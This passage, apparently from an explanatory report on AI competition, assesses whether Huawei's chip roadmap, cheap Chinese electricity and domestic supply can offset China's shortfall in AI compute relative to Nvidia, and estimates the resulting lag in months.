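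This loop depends on shared engineering more than on data. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer doesn't see what they do with it. The developer can learn from published variants, but so can everyone else, including American companies. The loop also has little to do with the size of China's population, since many of the users are abroad.

### Huawei and cheap electricity

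Others argue that China will soon have enough compute of its own. They point out that a company can do the same work with slower chips by using more of them, and that the extra electricity matters less in a country with abundant power. China already leads in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web, while data centres elsewhere are running short of power.

Somala and Bye report that Huawei aims to make its chips seven times as fast over the next two generations by building larger ones and using number formats with fewer bits. It also plans to link 8,192 chips into one tightly connected system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. By 2030 it hopes to stack layers of circuits, which would fit more computing power into the same area without printing finer circuits.

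Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't print circuits as finely as TSMC because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. Larger chips have more defects, and when thousands are linked, distant ones communicate more slowly. Nvidia is also improving, and reportedly plans to stack circuits in 2028, two years before Huawei.

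Memory may be an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. If Chinese developers had to rely only on Huawei, and its annual output were a fair guide to the chips they could use, a 25-fold deficit would mean a lag of about 14 months with threefold software progress, or 10 months with tenfold progress. A 100-fold deficit would mean a lag of about 20 months with threefold progress, or 14 with tenfold.

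Cheap power does not make up for a shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips sold by August 2026. The whole supply would therefore fill about nine sites like Horinger, which together would have less than two thirds of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

Huawei's chips are a more plausible substitute for Nvidia's in running models than in training them. Answering a user's question takes far fewer chips working together than a frontier training run, so slow connections between chips matter less. Each domestic chip that serves users can free an Nvidia chip for research, which would reduce the shortage of computing power for training even if Huawei never caught up. How much this helps depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet growing demand from users.
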